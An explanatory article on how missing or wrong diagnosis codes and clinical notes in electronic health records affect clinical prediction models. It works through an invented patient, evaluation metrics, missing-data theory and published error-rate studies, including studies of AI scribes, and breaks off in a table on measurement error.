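# Clinical prediction models with missing or wrong patient records, and whether adding free text helps

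## What does a clinical prediction model read, and what can be missing or wrong in it?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical formula or computer program that takes in facts about a patient and returns a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Hospitals use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of dying, returning to hospital within a month, or developing a new disease such as heart failure. To train a model, developers gather the records of past patients whose outcomes they know and adjust the model until its probabilities fit those outcomes.

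A clinical prediction model takes its facts from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's care. About 95% of US hospitals keep EHRs, according to *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics* (2024), a review of methods for missing data. An EHR holds structured data (fixed fields such as laboratory values, drugs and diagnosis codes) and free text (notes and reports in ordinary language). Clinicians and billing staff fill it in to treat patients and to get paid, and either part can be missing, late or wrong. Some researchers argue that these faults affect a model less if it reads both parts rather than codes alone, because a fact missing from one part may be recorded in the other.

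### One patient's record

Ruth, an invented patient, is 74 and arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Her record includes structured data. A monitor sends her heart rate and oxygen level, a nurse types in her temperature, and the laboratory reports her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. Over two days, her creatinine rises from 0.9 to 1.9 milligrams per deciliter.

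The physician writes in a note that Ruth has had high blood pressure for years and breathlessness for three days, that her chest X-ray shows a shadow, and that she probably has pneumonia. Nobody at the hospital knows that she also has diabetes, which she controls by diet under the care of a clinic in another network.

A coder assigns Ruth's diagnosis codes only after she goes home on the fifth day. These codes are standard disease labels from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). For instance, J18.9 stands for pneumonia with no organism specified. MIMIC, a heavily used public dataset of hospital stays, has a *diagnoses_icd* table whose codes are assigned in the same way. Trained staff read the signed notes and decide which diagnoses to list on the bill at discharge.

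Coders in the United States follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the federal agencies for public health insurance (CMS) and health statistics (NCHS). If a physician still calls a hospital inpatient's diagnosis "probable" at discharge, the coder must code it as though it were established, so Ruth receives a pneumonia code. For an outpatient, the coder would record the symptom instead. Coders don't code an abnormal laboratory result unless the clinician notes that it matters. Ruth's physician never mentioned the creatinine, so the coder leaves out kidney injury. Two weeks later an ultrasound shows that her illness was heart failure all along, but the pneumonia code stays in the record of her stay.

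### From record to numbers

A model calculates with numbers. Temperatures and creatinine values are numbers already. For codes, the common method gives each disease a column and puts a 1 in it if the patient's record contains the code and a 0 if it does not, as Han, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records*, describe. Here is Ruth's row for six diseases, under the row that a perfect record would give:

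| | High blood pressure | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Kidney injury | Diabetes | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth's codes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real row may have a thousand columns, nearly all of them 0.

Free text takes more work to turn into numbers. The simplest method counts words, with one column for each word, such as "breathless" or "pneumonia". Counting discards word order, so "no pneumonia, has heart failure" and "no heart failure, has pneumonia" produce identical rows. Newer systems use a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to turn each passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A multimodal model, which takes in both codes and text, must also combine the two sets of numbers, a step called fusion.

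### Measuring the predictions

Suppose a model estimates the risk that each of ten patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its estimates are 90, 80, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent. Two patients do return, the ones with estimated risks of 80 and 50 percent.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Pairing each of the two patients who returned with each of the eight who did not gives 16 pairs. The returning patient with a score of 80 ranks above seven of the eight, and the one with a score of 50 ranks above six, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

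AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged. If the hospital flags the top two patients, it identifies one of the two patients who returned, so precision is 1/2. If it flags the top four, it identifies both, and precision is 2/4. A standard approximation of AUPRC averages the precision at each rank where a patient returned, which gives 0.50 here. Random guessing would score about 0.2, the share of patients who returned.

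Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten risks add up to 4 expected returns, but only 2 occurred, so the model overestimates by a factor of two. Halving every risk would correct the total without changing the order of the patients, so AUROC and AUPRC would stay the same. A model can therefore rank patients well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for ovarian tumors that reached an AUROC of 0.91 when tested on 894 women, yet 23% more of the women had cancer than it had predicted. A stricter check is to compare predictions with outcomes among patients with similar predicted risks. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome.

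Specialists disagree about which ranking measure to prefer when the outcome is rare. In its *ESR Essentials* recommendations (2025), the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics favors AUPRC, arguing that AUROC can be misleadingly high when a large majority of patients do not have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues reject this argument, objecting that AUPRC does not directly account for patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged and that its value changes with the frequency of the outcome.

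McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that swapping two neighboring patients who are ranked in the wrong order always raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more if they are near the top of the ranking. Among the ten patients, moving the returner at 80 above the patient at 90 lifts AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and AUPRC from 0.50 to 0.75. Moving the returner at 50 above the patient at 60 lifts AUROC just as much, but AUPRC only to 0.58. So AUPRC suits a hospital that can act only on its few highest scores, whether or not the outcome is rare. However, McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favor groups of patients in whom the outcome is more common.

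### The kinds of fault

Ruth's codes omit heart failure, kidney injury and diabetes, and wrongly include pneumonia. A coder can also enter a related code instead of the right one, such as type 1 diabetes instead of type 2, which leaves a wrong 1 and a wrong 0 in the same row. *Accessing and utilizing clinical and genomic data from an electronic health record* (2023) lists upcoding, which means choosing a more serious code to get a higher payment, as one source of false codes. When a bill has room for only a few codes, staff tend to keep the ones that pay the most and leave lower-paying diagnoses out of the record.

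A clinical note may be missing because the physician has not written it yet or because another hospital holds it. A note may also contain a false statement. For example, a physician who pastes last year's history into today's note may list a drug that the patient no longer takes.

Late entries are harder to spot because the finished record looks complete. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 but dates it 8:20, the approximate time of the bedside visit. A researcher who trusts the 8:20 timestamp will train a model to use that observation in a 9:00 prediction, even though it wasn't in the record until 10:13. Diagnosis codes are a more serious problem because most are added after discharge and don't show when the diagnosis was made. A model that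 predicts an event during a hospital stay from that stay's codes is using information from after the time of prediction. Researchers call this label leakage, and it makes a model look better in testing than it can be on a ward.

Some errors arise after clinicians have recorded the data, when engineers copy it out of the hospital's systems or researchers reshape it. If 30% of patients in a dataset have no age, Albu and colleagues suspect a broken link between tables, because hospitals know the age of almost everyone they treat.

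All the faults so far affect a model's inputs, the facts it uses to make a prediction. Training also needs outcome labels, which record whether each past patient had the event (1) or not (0), and these can be wrong too. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies and treated errors in the labels, or label noise, as a separate problem from missing or altered inputs. Their examples include developers who used a recorded treatment as a stand-in for the disease, and experts who disagreed about the diagnosis.

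Ruth's missing heart failure code is a faulty input to a model that predicts death, but a faulty label for a model that predicts heart failure. Training on that label pushes the model to give patients like Ruth a low risk, and if her record is in the test data, a correct high prediction counts as a mistake. Albu and colleagues generally advise against taking outcomes from ICD codes. For kidney injury, they would calculate the outcome from creatinine values and the times of the blood samples, which could have caught Ruth's kidney injury.

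### Why values are missing

Statisticians sort missing values by cause, using three categories that Donald Rubin set out in 1976. The category matters because many models need a number in every field, and researchers usually fill the gaps by imputation, which estimates each missing value from the recorded ones.

A value is missing completely at random when the gap is unrelated to the patient, so the patients with gaps are a random sample of all patients. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result.

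"Missing at random" is a misleading term for data in which other recorded facts fully explain any difference between the missing and the recorded values. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with simulated blood pressures. Among young people without cardiovascular disease, 80% have no reading, and the group's average pressure is 110. Among elderly people with cardiovascular disease, only 10% have no reading, and the average is 135. The average recorded pressure is therefore higher than the average for everyone. Within each group, though, people with and without readings have similar pressures, so imputation that accounts for age and disease gives sound estimates.

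A value is missing not at random when its absence depends on the value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index, which relates weight to height. Clinicians are more likely to weigh patients who look overweight. Among patients whose records are otherwise the same, those without a measurement will therefore tend to be lighter, and imputing their body mass index from the recorded values will give estimates that are too high.

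*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (2024) expresses the distinction in symbols. Let *m* be the pattern of gaps, *x*<sub>obs</sub> the recorded values and *x*<sub>mis</sub> the missing ones. The probability of *m* depends on neither set of values in the first category, on *x*<sub>obs</sub> alone in the second, and on *x*<sub>mis</sub> as well in the third. No test on the dataset can distinguish the second category from the third, because it would need the missing values. Researchers have to argue for one or the other from knowledge of how the clinic works.

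### Gaps that show and gaps that do not

A model can detect that a laboratory field is blank and use that information. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2022) shows that a missing result can suggest either a normal or an abnormal value. If a physician doesn't test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, because the patient has no fever, the value was most likely normal. But a physician may also skip an antibody test because the patient plainly has shingles, in which case the value was most likely abnormal.

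When a diagnosis code is absent, the column holds a 0 rather than a blank, just as it does for someone without the disease. Ruth's row has four zeros. The one for asthma is correct and the other three are wrong, but the row doesn't show which are which. Han and colleagues call a blank laboratory value a "known unknown" and an absent code an "unknown unknown". If any 0 could be wrong, Ruth's four zeros allow 16 possible true rows, and twenty zeros allow more than a million. The three categories of missingness still apply to codes, but we can't observe the pattern of gaps, *m*.

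Researchers usually take a 0 to mean that the patient does not have the disease. *Generate Analysis-Ready Data for Real-world Evidence* (2023), a tutorial on preparing such records, treats a patient with no recorded diagnosis of a disease as not having it, but marks an absent laboratory result as missing. The assumption that a 0 means no disease is safer when the record holds more information about the patient. Williams (2021), in *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, separates a "strong no", which rests on ample information, from a "weak no", which rests on little. Among 79,354 patients with type 2 diabetes, the number of earlier contacts with the health system ranged from 2 to 1,437, with a median of 22. A model receives the same 0 whether the patient had two contacts or a thousand. When Williams counted only the last two years before the study's starting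 date, the median fell to 4 contacts, and some diseases documented in the longer record became zeros.

Structured data rarely record that a clinician looked for a disease and did not find it. A note can record this with a phrase such as "no history of diabetes", but a note that never mentions a condition is as ambiguous as a 0 in structured data. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (2021) gives the example of homelessness, which some clinicians are uncomfortable asking about and others do not think is worth writing down.

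## How often are diagnosis codes and clinical notes missing or wrong?

Researchers have measured how often records are wrong by checking them against laboratory results, other parts of the same record, and the judgment of patients and physicians. The choice of reference can determine whether an entry counts as an error. Ruth's missing code for kidney injury is an omission when checked against her creatinine, but not when checked against what her physician wrote.

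### Codes checked against laboratory results

Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, studied seven conditions that a blood test can define: acute kidney injury, anemia, high potassium (hyperkalemia), and low levels of glucose, sodium, platelets or neutrophils (a type of white blood cell). They looked for these in three groups of hospital admissions between June 2018 and August 2022: 59,298 at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), 24,639 of children at Stanford Medicine in California, and 159,985 of adults at Stanford.

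They defined each condition in four ways. One definition counted any result beyond the hospital's own normal range. The other three used the same cutoffs at every hospital for mild, moderate and severe cases. They then checked whether each admission had at least one diagnosis code for the condition.

Mean sensitivity (also called recall), the share of admissions with the condition that have the code, was 0.203. Mean specificity, the share of admissions without the condition that lack the code, was 0.984. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 admissions had a condition, the code would be missing from about 80 of them and wrongly present in about 14 of the other 900.

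The table gives the percentage of admissions with a moderate or severe test result, followed by the percentage with a code.

| Condition | SickKids: test | SickKids: code | Stanford children: test | Stanford children: code | Stanford adults: test | Stanford adults: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| High potassium | 3.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
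| Low glucose | 3.5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Low sodium | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Low neutrophils | 5.6 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Anemia | 28.7 | 1.6 | 38.3 | 17.2 | 57.1 | 19.3 |
| Low platelets | 7.0 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 6.5 |

For these conditions, codes are missing far more often than they are wrongly added. At SickKids, 1,939 admissions had moderate or severe hyperkalemia, but only 38 admissions had a code for it. At least 1,901 of the 1,939 (98%) therefore lacked the code, and at most 38 codes could be false.

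A 1 in a patient's row can be less reliable than a 0. In the example of 1,000 patients, 14 of the 34 codes would be wrong, compared with 80 of the 966 zeros, because most patients don't have the condition. However, some of the codes counted as false belong to milder cases. Among Stanford's children, 4,238 admissions had an anemia code but only 1,912 had severe anemia. At least 2,326 of those codes are therefore false under the severe definition, although many of the children may have had mild or moderate anemia.

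The hospitals also differed far more in their codes than in their test results. Hyperkalemia had a code in 0.1% of admissions at SickKids and 1.4% of children's admissions at Stanford, which is about 22 times as often before rounding. By the fixed cutoffs, severe hyperkalemia was less than twice as common among Stanford's children (2.4% of admissions against 1.4% at SickKids). High potassium was more common at SickKids by each hospital's own normal range (9.2% against 6.5%), but the two hospitals use different ranges.

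The hospitals also differed at the ward level. At Stanford, wards with more abnormal results among young patients also tended to have more codes, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.87 depending on the condition. At SickKids the correlations ran from 0.01 to 0.36, so the number of codes on a ward was a poor guide to how many of its patients had the condition. Guo and colleagues suggest that Canadian and US coding practices may differ, and that some of the gap may come from how each hospital stores and processes its data.

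Many of the omissions probably began with the physician's note rather than the coder, as with Ruth's kidney injury. Laboratory results are also incomplete, because a patient who was never tested counts as not having the condition, and SickKids ran fewer tests per day than Stanford. Guo and colleagues chose the seven conditions because a single test can define each one, and they point out that researchers might have to read the charts for more complex diagnoses.

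### Codes checked against discharge summaries

In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) treated physicians' own words as the truth. They studied MIMIC-III, which covers intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. They estimated that having two professional coders recode all 52,726 discharge summaries would cost about $316,000, so they used software instead.

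Searle and colleagues found a short list of final diagnoses, such as "HTN, DM, Osteoarthritis" (hypertension, diabetes and osteoarthritis), in 92% of the discharge summaries. They ran MedCAT, a program that recognizes medical terms and matches them to codes, on every list, limiting it to the 400 most frequent codes in the dataset. If MedCAT found a diagnosis that had not been coded for the admission, they counted its code as potentially missing. A doctoral student and a qualified coder then checked a sample of 1,580 such cases and judged 88% of them correct. The researchers dropped the codes that failed this check.

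Among the ten most common codes, the share of occurrences that were potentially missing ranged from 0 to 35%. The most common code, for ordinary high blood pressure, was missing 3,312 times (16%). Longer lists of diagnoses had more missing codes (a correlation of 0.50), which fits the researchers' suggestion that coders working to a daily quota overlook more in complicated cases.

The method can both undercount and overcount missing codes. MedCAT processed only the final list, so it could not detect a missing code for a diagnosis that the physician mentioned elsewhere in the summary. About one in eight of the sampled cases was wrong, and some other apparent omissions may be differences in detail. If the list has only "septicemia" but the coder found the type of infection earlier in the summary and coded that, MedCAT would report the general code as missing. The study also gives no rate of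 false codes, because a code with no match in the list may be based on another part of the record.

These percentages are much lower than the 80% that Guo and colleagues' mean sensitivity implies. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different hospitals and conditions, but it suggests that many diagnoses are lost before coding, when a physician sees an abnormal result and doesn't write it down as a diagnosis.

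Searle and colleagues also cite two reviews of coding in British hospitals. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 98% in one, and error rates ranged from 1% to 45.8% in the other. The range in the first review may be partly due to differences in how the codes were checked. Some hospitals compared them with clinical text and others with disease registries, and some of the checkers were not trained coders.

### Missing notes and mistaken notes

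In MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, 24.5% of patients had no discharge summary, according to *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025). The hospital may hold notes that the research dataset lacks. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *EHRCon* that MIMIC-IV also lacks the notes that physicians and nurses write during a stay. Discharge summaries can also be incomplete. Searle and colleagues could not find a list of final diagnoses in 8% of those in MIMIC-III. In the handful that they inspected, the reasons included the patient's death and administrative errors.

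In 2017, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems about mistakes in their notes, and reported the results in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (2020). They invited 136,815 people, and 29,656 replied. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one of their outpatient notes in the past year, 4,830 (21.1%) had at some point found what they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling. About 42% of these patients called the mistake serious.

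Of 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, 27.5% involved diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14% drugs or allergies. One patient's notes recorded a lung cancer that the patient had never had. Another patient found a drug dose that was wrong by a factor of ten, and 23 people had read notes about somebody else.

The 21.1% is a share of patients, not of notes. Patients who had read more notes had more chances to find a mistake, and 9.9% of those who had read one note reported one, compared with 27% of those who had read four or more. Only about a fifth of the invited patients replied, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply. But patients also overlook mistakes. Respondents who worked in health care reported them more often than other respondents (30.9% against 19.4%), perhaps because they understood more of what they read.

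Smaller surveys found somewhat lower rates. In *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, 79 of 445 patients (17.8%) had noticed errors in their records, and in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 (12.4%) had. According to the second paper, some reports may be disagreements between patient and clinician. In *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*, for example, one patient disputed having agreed to start a drug. That study classed 590 of 1,655 comments (35.7%) as reporting errors, gaps or disagreements, but people are more likely to comment when something is wrong, so this percentage can't be used as an error rate.

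### Disagreements between notes and tables

Researchers can also compare a patient's notes with the database entries in the same record. For EHRCon, Kwon and colleagues identified 4,101 items in 105 MIMIC-III notes that the hospital's database should also contain, such as a white blood cell count of 10.0 or a dose of an antibiotic. Trained annotators searched 13 database tables for each item and marked it as inconsistent if any detail differed, including the value, unit or time.

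They marked 1,168 items, or 28%. Discharge summaries had the highest rate, at 38%, compared with about 20% for physicians' notes and 21% for nurses' notes. Kwon and colleagues suggest that errors are more likely in discharge summaries because physicians write them at the end of a stay and have to recall several days of events. This is a reason for caution about the under-coding study, which treated discharge summaries as the correct record.

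Many of the disagreements matter little for prediction. About 56% concerned time, and in 58% of those the note and the table were exactly one hour apart, which may be a software fault. Excluding the one-hour differences would lower the overall disagreement rate from 28% to about 19%. Others were more substantial, such as a note that mentioned high blood pressure when the tables had no such diagnosis.

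Many statements in notes are interpretations, which have no single matching entry in a table. For example, to verify that a patient's condition improved after a treatment, an annotator has to look at the measurements before and after it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the check to such statements in *Towards Error-Free EHRs*. They examined 8,042 items in 105 MIMIC-III notes and found that the tables did not support 2,195 (27%). The unsupported share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' notes.

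Both figures measure disagreement between notes and tables, not the error rate of either. Kwon and colleagues treated neither source as the truth because both can contain mistakes, so a disagreement doesn't show which source is right.

### Notes drafted by AI scribes

Many physicians now use an AI scribe, software that listens to the visit and drafts a note, which the physician corrects and signs. Scribes introduce a new source of error but may also remove some old ones.

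*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The 31 participating physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. The physicians judged that 18% of the rated drafts left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information that was never discussed, and 9.3% contained inaccurate or misattributed information from the conversation. These groups overlap, and 68% of the rated drafts had no problem that lowered their score.

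The physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if it stayed in the note. One draft listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it. In a less serious case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

Taylor and colleagues measured errors in draft notes. Signed notes should have fewer errors if physicians correct the ones they find, but some physicians may not look closely. Among 960 notes with editing data, physicians signed 14.9% without changing a word, though some of those drafts may have needed no changes. The participants were volunteers who judged notes from their own visits, and few rated as many notes as the researchers had asked for.

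*One note in three*, published in August 2026, has a larger catalog of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and counted 618 errors of 17 types. The number of distinct errors is smaller, because the same error can be counted more than once and one product wrote two notes for every consultation. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) retells a case from the study's test scenarios. A clinician suggests a thumb splint, then decides on a wrist brace instead, and the scribe records that the clinician applied the splint. A physician skimming the draft could easily miss the mistake, because the clinician did mention a splint.

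Published error rates for AI scribes vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies found invented content at rates of around 1 to 3%, but the studies define it differently. The rate depends just as much on whether researchers count errors per fact or per note. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera got 46 of 2,160 data points (about 2%) wrong in simulated medication histories. If each note contained 30 such facts, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 45% of notes would contain at least one error.

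*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports that, of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something relevant. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and it was summarizing existing records rather than listening to a conversation, so these percentages are weak evidence about how often today's AI scribes make errors.

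Newer reports show that clinical notes still contain errors, but not how often. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarizes a comparison in which two AI scribes eased some signs of physician burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch found scribes making these drug-name and diagnosis errors in England.

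An AI scribe can also copy someone else's mistake. In simulated visits with an interpreter, described in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two products carried 11 and 12 of the interpreter's 20 errors into the note. Ten of the 20 errors were in translating the patient's words, and the products carried over 8 and 10 of those. A physician who doesn't speak the patient's language would also have trouble catching those errors.

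Few studies compare scribes' notes with physicians' own. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by a clinician and one by the scribe for the same appointment. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 out of 5, against 4.67), while the scribe's scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but scribes may leave out less than clinicians do, even though omission was the most common fault in the Davis drafts.

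### How scribes change coding

A fuller note gives coders more to code, and some scribes suggest codes themselves. Caroline Pearson, director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, says investors, insurers and hospitals privately agree that scribes increase "coding intensity" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). The term covers both the diagnoses on a bill and the complexity level a physician bills for a visit.

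Most of the evidence concerns the level at which visits are billed rather than the diagnoses recorded. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six health systems that adopted AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The rise can't all be attributed to scribes, because the study had no comparison group, the billing rules changed in 2021, and adoption only sped up toward the end of the period.

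A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared physicians who used AI scribes with physicians who did not. Users billed 5.8% more relative value units, the measure that sets US physicians' pay, according to TechTarget's *Study: AI scribes boost physician productivity, increase revenue*. UCSF acknowledges that the increase could come from extra services or changed coding, and that the users were early adopters at a single health system.

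Changes in the number of diagnoses are more directly relevant to prediction. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) gives two examples. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses per visit that raise insurers' payments rose by 14%, according to an analysis that the scribe's vendor published. At Texas Oncology, physicians documented 4.1 diagnoses per visit with a scribe, up from 3.0.

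Dai and colleagues argue that such increases often come from coding conditions that busy clinicians used to leave out. This is plausible because many abnormal results at SickKids and Stanford had no code. But the increases could also come from adding diagnoses that patients don't have, and Dai and colleagues cite no check of the new codes against test results or charts.

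## How does a missing or wrong code change a prediction?

A missing or wrong code in a patient's record changes the risk that a finished model estimates for that patient. Faulty codes can also do harm earlier, when developers train the model. If they appear in thousands of past records, they change the model itself, which affects every later patient.

### One patient's risk

Logistic regression, one of the most widely used prediction models, is simple enough to work through by hand. It gives each patient a score, which starts at a fixed number (the intercept) and rises or falls by a set weight for each code in the record. Here is an invented model for the risk of dying within a year of leaving hospital:

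score = −4 + 0.8 × diabetes + 1.5 × heart failure + 1.2 × kidney disease

Each disease stands for the 1 or 0 in the patient's row of codes. The model then converts the score into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>), where *e* is about 2.718

Ruth, the patient with the faulty record, has all three diseases if her kidney injury counts as kidney disease. Suppose the hospital arranges an early follow-up visit for anyone with a predicted risk above 20%.

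| Ruth's record | Score | Predicted risk | Follow-up visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three codes present | −0.5 | 38% | Yes |
| Diabetes missing | −1.3 | 21% | Yes |
| Kidney disease missing | −1.7 | 15% | No |
| Heart failure missing | −2.0 | 12% | No |
| All three missing | −4.0 | 1.8% | No |

Ruth's actual chance of dying is the same in every row. Losing the heart failure code alone cuts her predicted risk from 38% to 12%, so she no longer gets the visit. Her real record lacks all three codes, so the model would give her the same 1.8% as a patient with none of the diseases.

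A false code makes the predicted risk too high. A patient with diabetes and kidney disease but a healthy heart should have a predicted risk of 12%. A mistaken heart failure code raises it to 38%, and the hospital arranges a visit that the patient may not need.

The score is the logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Deleting the heart failure code therefore always divides the odds by *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5, but the change in risk depends on the rest of the record. Ruth's risk falls by 26 percentage points. For a patient with heart failure and neither of the other diseases, the risk falls by only about 6 points, from 7.6% to 1.8%, and the hospital's decision stays the same.

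Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, measured how much coding errors change patients' estimated risk of death. They reviewed charts from ten German hospitals to identify patients with severe sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. They fitted two logistic regressions to predict death, one using risk factors from the charts and the other using the same factors from the codes. For the median risk factor, the codes captured 53.2% of the patients who had it.

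The two risk estimates had a correlation of 0.54 across patients, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The second model had learned its weights from the codes, so the disagreement didn't come from applying weights meant for better data. Fitting a model to incomplete codes can't recover the information they lack.

### What a model learns from faulty codes

Suppose 40% of past patients with a disease died, compared with 10% of those without it. If every code is correct, a logistic regression that uses only this disease's code learns a weight of 1.79, the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' odds of death. A false code moves a patient without the disease into the coded group, and a missing code leaves a patient with the disease in the uncoded group. Both errors bring the death rates of the coded and uncoded groups closer together, so the model learns a weight closer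 to zero.

VanderWeele (2023), in *Measurement Error*, a set of lecture notes, gives a formula for the share of codes that are true. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, then

share of codes that are true = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A similar formula gives the share of zeros that are true. The gap in death rates that appears in the records is the real gap multiplied by a factor, which is the sum of the two shares minus 1. The weight shrinks toward zero as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and don't depend on whether the patient went on to have the outcome.

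VanderWeele applies a correction of this kind to a study of heavy drinking and breast cancer. In the recorded data, heavy drinkers had 3.5 more cases per 1,000 people than others. The study's measure of heavy drinking had a sensitivity of 68.8% and a specificity of 92.8%, and correcting for its errors raises the difference to 5.6 per 1,000.

Whether missing or false codes do more damage depends on how common the disease is. The next table gives the weight the one-code model would learn from 1,000 patients, with the same death rates of 40% and 10%.

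| Fault in the training records | Disease in 20 of 1,000 | Disease in 600 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Half of the true codes deleted | 1.76 | 0.81 |
| False codes given to 5% of patients without the disease | 0.73 | 1.75 |

For the rare disease, deleting half the codes leaves 10 patients with the disease among the 990 without a code, too few to change that group's death rate noticeably. Wrongly adding the code to 5% of the 980 patients without the disease has a larger effect, because it puts 49 people in the coded group with only 20 real cases. For the common disease, deleted codes have the larger effect. De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, derived the same rule for vaccination records. False records of vaccination (imperfect specificity) matter most when few people are vaccinated,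 and missing records (imperfect sensitivity) matter most when many are.

When a model uses several codes, missing or wrong ones can make some weights larger. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe the shrinkage of estimated effects toward zero as a rule with many exceptions, including that an error in one variable can push the estimated effect of another in either direction. For example, heart failure and kidney disease often occur together. If coders leave out many heart failure codes, the kidney code partly stands in for the missing ones, and the model gives it too much weight.

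A larger dataset doesn't remove this distortion. Van Smeden and colleagues explain that more records make an estimate more precise, but it still converges on the distorted value. If the records had the faults in the table, a model trained on ten million of them would learn the same shrunken weights as one trained on ten thousand, but with less random variation.

### Ranking and calibration

A shrunken weight can still give calibrated predictions. In the example with 49 false codes, about 19% of the coded patients die, and a model trained on those records predicts that rate for them. This estimate is right for a patient if the hospital knows only that the code is present and if new records contain errors at the same rate as the old ones.

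The ranking still gets worse, because patients whose code is missing receive the same score as patients without the disease, whatever weight the model gives the code. For the disease that affects 600 of 1,000 patients, deleting half the codes lowers the one-code model's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.59.

A model becomes poorly calibrated when the error rate differs between training and use. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* by simulating patients whose outcome depended on a measurement such as body weight. They added random error to the measurement, trained a logistic regression on 2,000 patients, and tested it on 2,000 others with the same or a different amount of error. They repeated each test 10,000 times.

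| Measurement in use, compared with training | AUROC in training | AUROC in use | Calibration slope in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Equally precise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

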